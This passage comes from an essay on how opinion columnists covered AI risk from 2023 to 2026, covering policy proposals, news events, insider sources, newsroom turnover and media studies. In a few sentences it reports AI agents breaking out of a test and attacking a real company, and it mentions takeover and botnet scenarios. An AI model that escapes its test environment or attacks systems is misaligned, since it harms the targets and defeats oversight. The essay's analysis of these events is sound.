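Forlini complained that Coxon had not said what anyone was supposed to do. Coxon gave ordinary readers no advice, but he did say what companies and governments should do. He wanted the American laboratories to agree on a pace, and thought that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He said on Fox News that people had no choice but to cooperate internationally, and The Daily Wire shared the clip with disapproval.

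The week before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a stronger measure, a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a regulator. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September, and it has not become law. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason objected in November that this would criminalize some of today's AI. A precursor clause has to cover existing or nearly existing systems to work in time, so Reason was partly objecting to what the bill is meant to do. That month Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is closer to what Hubinger had said he feared.

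Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, four days after the resignation. He worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In January he had wanted only limited rules until there was stronger evidence. Sharp treated the new warning as another in a long series of exaggerations.

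On November 30, in Part 2 of the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, as Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors were carrying on with their work. The delay is some evidence against the cartel theory, because it set back Anthropic but not its rivals. It is also a fair illustration of Coxon's claim that one company cannot solve the problem alone.

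Lowry had the strongest objection to any larger slowdown. He thought nobody could trust a deal with China, which might use it to overtake the United States in secret. Thomas Friedman had argued in May for working with Beijing against a common enemy, and the two governments agreed in September to a dialogue on superintelligence. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke, in her December column "The AI arms race has a new front", noted that Trump gave no details. The dialogue is not yet a deal that anyone could cheat on, so Lowry's worry will matter when someone proposes limits. Answering it will require a way to check compliance, which the signers of the pause letter had not offered either.

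### 2023 and 2026 compared

Apart from the chief executives who signed the extinction statement, most of the people who warned about AI in 2023 were outside the AI companies or, like Hinton, left before speaking. In 2024, all four signers of the employees' right-to-warn letter who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. In 2026 the warnings that mattered came from staff, and Hubinger, Marks and Benton gave their names.

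Columnists also had better evidence than in 2023, when they could cite a strange conversation with Bing and a survey that researchers had answered before ChatGPT existed. In 2026 they could point to AI agents that had broken out of a test and attacked a real company. But that is evidence of a loss of control, and the claim that such a loss could lead to human extinction still rests on argument.

Hubinger's 10 percent resembles the figure that circulated in 2023, but it is a much grimmer forecast. Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years, whereas the earlier question set no time limit and covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The earlier figure, however, was a survey median rather than one person's estimate.

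The 2023 pause letter had called for a halt to all larger models. By 2026 people could name the step that frightened them, so their demands were more specific. They wanted companies to slow or stop work on AI that improves itself. They also had a bill, which the 2023 signers never had.

Opinion on AI risk has not split along party lines as it does on most subjects. A year after Maureen Dowd reported that sympathetic members of Congress were keeping quiet, Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within two days of Coxon's post, according to Lichtenberg. Cruz had sponsored the attempt to block state AI laws. Sanders, at the opposite political end of the Senate, wanted a ban. Day disagreed with his own magazine's executive director, and the left was split between alarm in The Nation and scorn in Jacobin.

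*‘In the interest of abundant neglect’* (Carpenter, 2026) quoted the New York Times, which called anxiety about AI "a rare issue" on which many voters in both parties could agree. But Carpenter expected Democrats to do nothing about it even if they won the House, because AI companies had spent heavily on that year's elections and some Democrats had received millions from groups tied to the industry.

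## Whether events caused the changes

When columnists turned to a new subject, they usually named an event, such as a chatbot's strange behavior, a new Chinese model, a disappointing release or a resignation. Those events may have changed their minds, but people in AI companies and government may also have influenced them in private, the products they used may have impressed them, or newspapers may have changed who was writing. Each explanation would produce different patterns in the columns, which can help to separate them, although several could be true at once.

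### News events

If events caused the changes, columns should change soon after an event, and writers who respond to the same event should mostly move in the same direction. Similar events should also get similar responses.

The timing is mostly consistent with events having caused the changes. Doubts about AI progress filled opinion pages within weeks of GPT-5's release, Thomas Friedman interrupted his columns on the Iran war to write about Claude Mythos, and columnists were writing about extinction again within two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The main exception is the idea of a race with China, which executives had promoted for months before DeepSeek released R1.

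The direction of the changes fits events much less well, because writers often drew opposite conclusions from the same event. In December 2025, when Republicans were again trying to override state AI laws, a writer for Reason (2025) called worries about federal overreach understandable but saw "strong reasons to oppose state-level regulation". Schneier on Security argued that the same effort would let companies tell Washington what they wanted while leaving state representatives powerless.

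The table pairs 12 pieces by event, some of them guest essays or magazine articles. The framing labels are judgments. The selection favors disagreement, so the table illustrates how differently writers could interpret an event, not how often they disagreed.

| Writer | Date | Event named | Framing | Policy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noonan, The Wall Street Journal | Spring 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction | A pause of a few years and a "World Congress" |
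| Bailey, Reason | Spring 2023 | Pause letter | Abundance | No pause |
| Shapiro, syndicated | Early 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | Race | Beat China |
| Tufekci, The New York Times | Early 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | Readiness | Drop containment, protect networks, rebuild institutions |
| Klein, The New York Times | August 2025 | GPT-5 | Readiness | Perhaps more than ordinary taxes on very profitable AI companies |
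| Marcus, Times guest essay | September 2025 | GPT-5 | Doubt | Laws on deepfakes, energy use and other burdens on the public |
| Reason | December 2025 | Effort to override state AI laws | Abundance | Keep states from regulating AI |
| Schneier on Security | December 2025 | Effort to override state AI laws | None of the five (corporate power) | Leave states free to regulate AI |
| Friedman, The New York Times | April 2026 | Claude Mythos | Readiness | Control who gets such models and build defenses with China |
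| Newport, Times guest essay | June 2026 | Claude Mythos and an Anthropic report on AI that builds itself | Doubt | Compulsory government tests before release |
| Day, The American Conservative | Fall 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Readiness | Take threats to digital systems seriously |
| Newport, his website | September 2026 | Hugging Face attack and warnings by Anthropic staff | Doubt | Government intervention in the companies |

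Ezra Klein and Gary Marcus both thought GPT-5 was a modest advance, but Klein cared more about how widely people used AI, while Marcus cared more about what it still could not do. In most of the pairs, a writer's existing beliefs predict the column better than the event does.

Cal Newport and Andrew Day are an exception to the pattern of disagreement. They disagreed about superintelligence, but both took the Hugging Face attack as a sign of a serious problem. We therefore can't tell from a writer's framing what they want done.

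Similar events also got very different responses. Lichtenberg counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023, and it drew a far larger audience than the earlier ones. He attributed much of the difference to anger about data centers. That anger was strong enough that summer that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new construction.

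At least one columnist had noticed the anger early. On February 19 Will Bunch complained in The Philadelphia Inquirer that leaders of both parties had embraced their donors' ambitions for data centers and AI, although most of their voters wanted strict regulation. He added that a pro-AI political group had raised $125 million the year before to influence the midterm elections. Events explain when columnists wrote, but the public's mood probably affected how many people listened more than events did.

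### Briefings from insiders

If private briefings caused the changes, columnists with good sources in the companies and in government should have changed what they wrote about AI risk before the public evidence changed. Columnists without such sources should have changed later or not at all.

Klein's March 2025 episode is the best example, because he opened it by describing the calls he had been getting from both places. Friedman is another, because he relied on Craig Mundie for his first look at GPT-4 and for the plans he proposed in 2025 and 2026. Friedman's proposals changed when Mundie's did.

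Klein's sources were already telling him in 2023 that they were afraid of what they were building. Fear that stays roughly constant can't explain why columns became calmer and then alarmed again. By 2025 the sources had changed their predicted dates, which helps explain Klein's new urgency that spring, but not why he stopped giving a deadline in August although Dario Amodei, for one, kept his.

Coxon's claim that insiders toned down their fears for the press complicates this further. If he was right, columnists who relied on what insiders told reporters would have been calmer than the insiders.

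Some evidence suggests that sources affect the tone of AI coverage. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers 208 articles about AI from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, which three graduate students coded by hand. The articles were published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Coverage was generally cautious, but it was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. This may be because sellers persuade reporters, or because reporters who want a positive product story don't interview anyone else.

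People in the industry did not think the coverage favored them. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reported that technologists complained in private of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* examined whom the Times cites on AI and whom it leaves out. That is a sensible way to study influence, but it can find only sources who appear in print. It would miss the calls Klein received if he had not mentioned them.

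### The writers' own use of AI

If using AI products changed columnists' minds, columnists should have become more impressed after trying a new product, and the heaviest users should have been the most impressed.

Several columns fit the explanation that firsthand experience with AI changed columnists' views. Kevin Roose's main worry changed after he spent two hours with Bing, and by 2025 he used AI constantly and firmly believed in its rapid progress. Deep Research and GPT-5 each impressed Klein. GPT-4 impressed Friedman, though Mundie was operating it.

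GPT-5 is a better test than any of these, because OpenAI gave it to everyone at almost the same time. It impressed Klein but confirmed Marcus's doubts. Using the product could not have caused Friedman's alarm over Mythos, because Anthropic would not sell the model to the public and he could not try it. Coxon's resignation did not involve a product.

Using the products seems to explain why some columnists took AI's abilities seriously. It explains fear of extinction poorly, because a chatbot's ability to write a good report is little evidence of whether a much stronger system would obey anyone. Bing was an exception, since it behaved badly in front of a columnist. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who expect a lot from AI probably use it more and so have more chances to be impressed.

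### New writers and the Washington Post

Turnover among columnists probably explains part of the change in coverage. When the Times lost Roose in August 2026, for example, it also lost the urgency of his columns. But turnover can't be the whole explanation, because it would change the average column without changing the views of the writers who stayed. Emma Brockes and Rutger Bregman both said they had changed their minds about AI, and Klein's own columns changed over time.

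The Washington Post went through the largest change. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and owns the Post, blocked its planned endorsement of Kamala Harris in October 2024. In February 2025 he told the opinion section to promote individual liberties and free markets and not to print opposing views. The opinion editor, David Shipley, tried to talk him out of it and then left. More than 75,000 digital subscribers canceled within 48 hours, according to Michigan Public's *A top 'Washington Post' columnist resigns, accusing publisher of killing piece* (2025). The columnist, Ruth Marcus, resigned in March because the publisher would not run her criticism of the order. She wrote that readers could no longer trust that columnists were writing what they believed, rather than "what the owner has deemed acceptable".

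In July, Poynter (2025) described buyouts at the Post that seemed designed to reduce the number of opinion writers. Its new opinion editor, Adam O'Neal, left a little more than a year after taking the job. In *Fare thee well, Adam O'Neal*, Sullivan blamed him and Bezos for the loss of many talented writers. She is a former Post media columnist and does not claim to be neutral, but the departures are easy to confirm. *Looking for Your Favorite Ex-Post Columnist* lists 22 people who had left the section since October 2024. Some of them now write for the Times, The Atlantic or The Free Press, so the Post's overhaul changed other opinion pages too.

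The list does not include Josh Tyrangiel, whom a short Bloomberg CityLab biography describes as a Post columnist writing about artificial intelligence. The profile for his newsletter, *Human, In the Loop*, lists him as a staff writer at The Atlantic, where Roose also went. His move may have had nothing to do with Bezos's order. He was also unlikely to have been the section's pessimist about AI, since he called his 2026 book *AI For Good*.

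Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026) found that after the overhaul, the Post's opinion section argued in unsigned editorials, podcasts and guest columns that America needed more data centers to help the economy, compete with China and power AI. These arguments combine the abundance and race framings. The section seldom mentioned that its owner's company depends on data centers.

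Others had made the same complaint in the fall of 2025. Michigan Public (2025) counted at least three editorials in two weeks that matched Bezos's financial or corporate interests without disclosing them. ScheerPost's *WaPo Defends Data Centers With Few Disclosures That Amazon Depends on Them* (2025), reprinted from the media watchdog FAIR, quoted a Post headline denying that data centers were the reason for rising electricity prices. It also noted that Amazon had invested in a company developing small nuclear reactors, which Amazon wanted for its data centers. Miranda Spivack, a former Post reporter, told FAIR that the editorial page had become less willing to name Bezos and Amazon.

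Spivack compared the Post's disclosure before and after the order, but nobody in these accounts did the same for what the section said about AI. In July 2024, before the order, the Post published Sam Altman's guest essay on the contest with authoritarian states. After the order, it still ran a guest essay by New York University researchers opposing the moratorium on state AI laws. Data centers also became more controversial over the same period, so an editorial page that had always liked them would have had more reason to say so.

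Bezos's order probably pushed the Post's AI commentary toward faster building, because a section told to promote free markets and reject opposing views has little room for columns demanding strict regulation. How far the commentary moved is unknown. The shift may not have depended on his financial interest, since a free-market page with a different owner might well have defended data centers too. The overhaul can't explain the changes in the columns this history follows most closely, because none of the ten recurring writers in this history worked for the Post.

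### What researchers have counted

Doomsday scenarios look much rarer in the available counts than in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which recalled that they had "flooded" the media by June 2023. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out 16,312 that reported harms or risks from AI and sort the risks into categories. About 51 percent of these articles covered risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception. Only 7.2 percent covered existential risk (6.7 percent in North America). Articles on existential risk made up less than 3 percent of all the AI articles the researchers had retrieved, including those that mentioned no harm.

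An average over almost three years could hide a surge lasting several weeks, so this doesn't refute Freethink. GPT-4o also put about 15 percent of examples in a plainly wrong category when the researchers checked it against 1,060 that people had sorted.

The best evidence that an event changed coverage concerns ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles that 18 popular news sites published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842, and the share with language about danger, as identified by software, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger. The share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 percent by one reader's count and from 31 to 67.5 percent by the other's.

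Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud, but coverage of vague threats from AI roughly doubled. The researchers did not claim that ChatGPT caused all these changes, and the period they studied ended on May 31, 2023, the day after the extinction statement.

Politics also made a difference. In the 27-country sample, 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets covered existential risk, against 6.8 percent from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 7,893 articles from American outlets and found that, in coverage of the safety and failures of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on machines that might annihilate humankind, while left-leaning ones concentrated on chatbots with weak safeguards. A newspaper that replaces its liberal writers with conservative ones might therefore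 print more about extinction, though the Post's editorials did not follow this pattern.

Other studies covered the big newspapers. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the Times and The Wall Street Journal wrote most often about AI's effects on society and the economy. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) built an index of "AI anxiety" from 1,682 headlines published in ten European and American newspapers before and after ChatGPT. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found frequent comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons in three newspapers. It presents journalists as participants in the drama they report. Even so, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) considered large-scale research on how people discuss AI a small field.

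We can learn little about columnists from these counts. Allaham and colleagues sorted articles by country, risk and political leaning, but did not separate opinion from news. Ryazanov and colleagues did not collect authors' names, so nobody could use their data to follow one writer. Paywalls are a further problem, because most of the ten recurring writers publish behind them. Ryazanov and colleagues left out the Times and the Post, and Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they tried to download for their 27-country study.

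It is therefore unknown whether columnists wrote about extinction more often than reporters did, or whether they led reporters or followed them. The samples also end too early to show the doubts of 2025 or the return of extinction warnings in 2026. A count of signed columns through 2026 that recorded writers' names could test the effect of turnover directly, by comparing the average column on each opinion page with the columns of writers who stayed.
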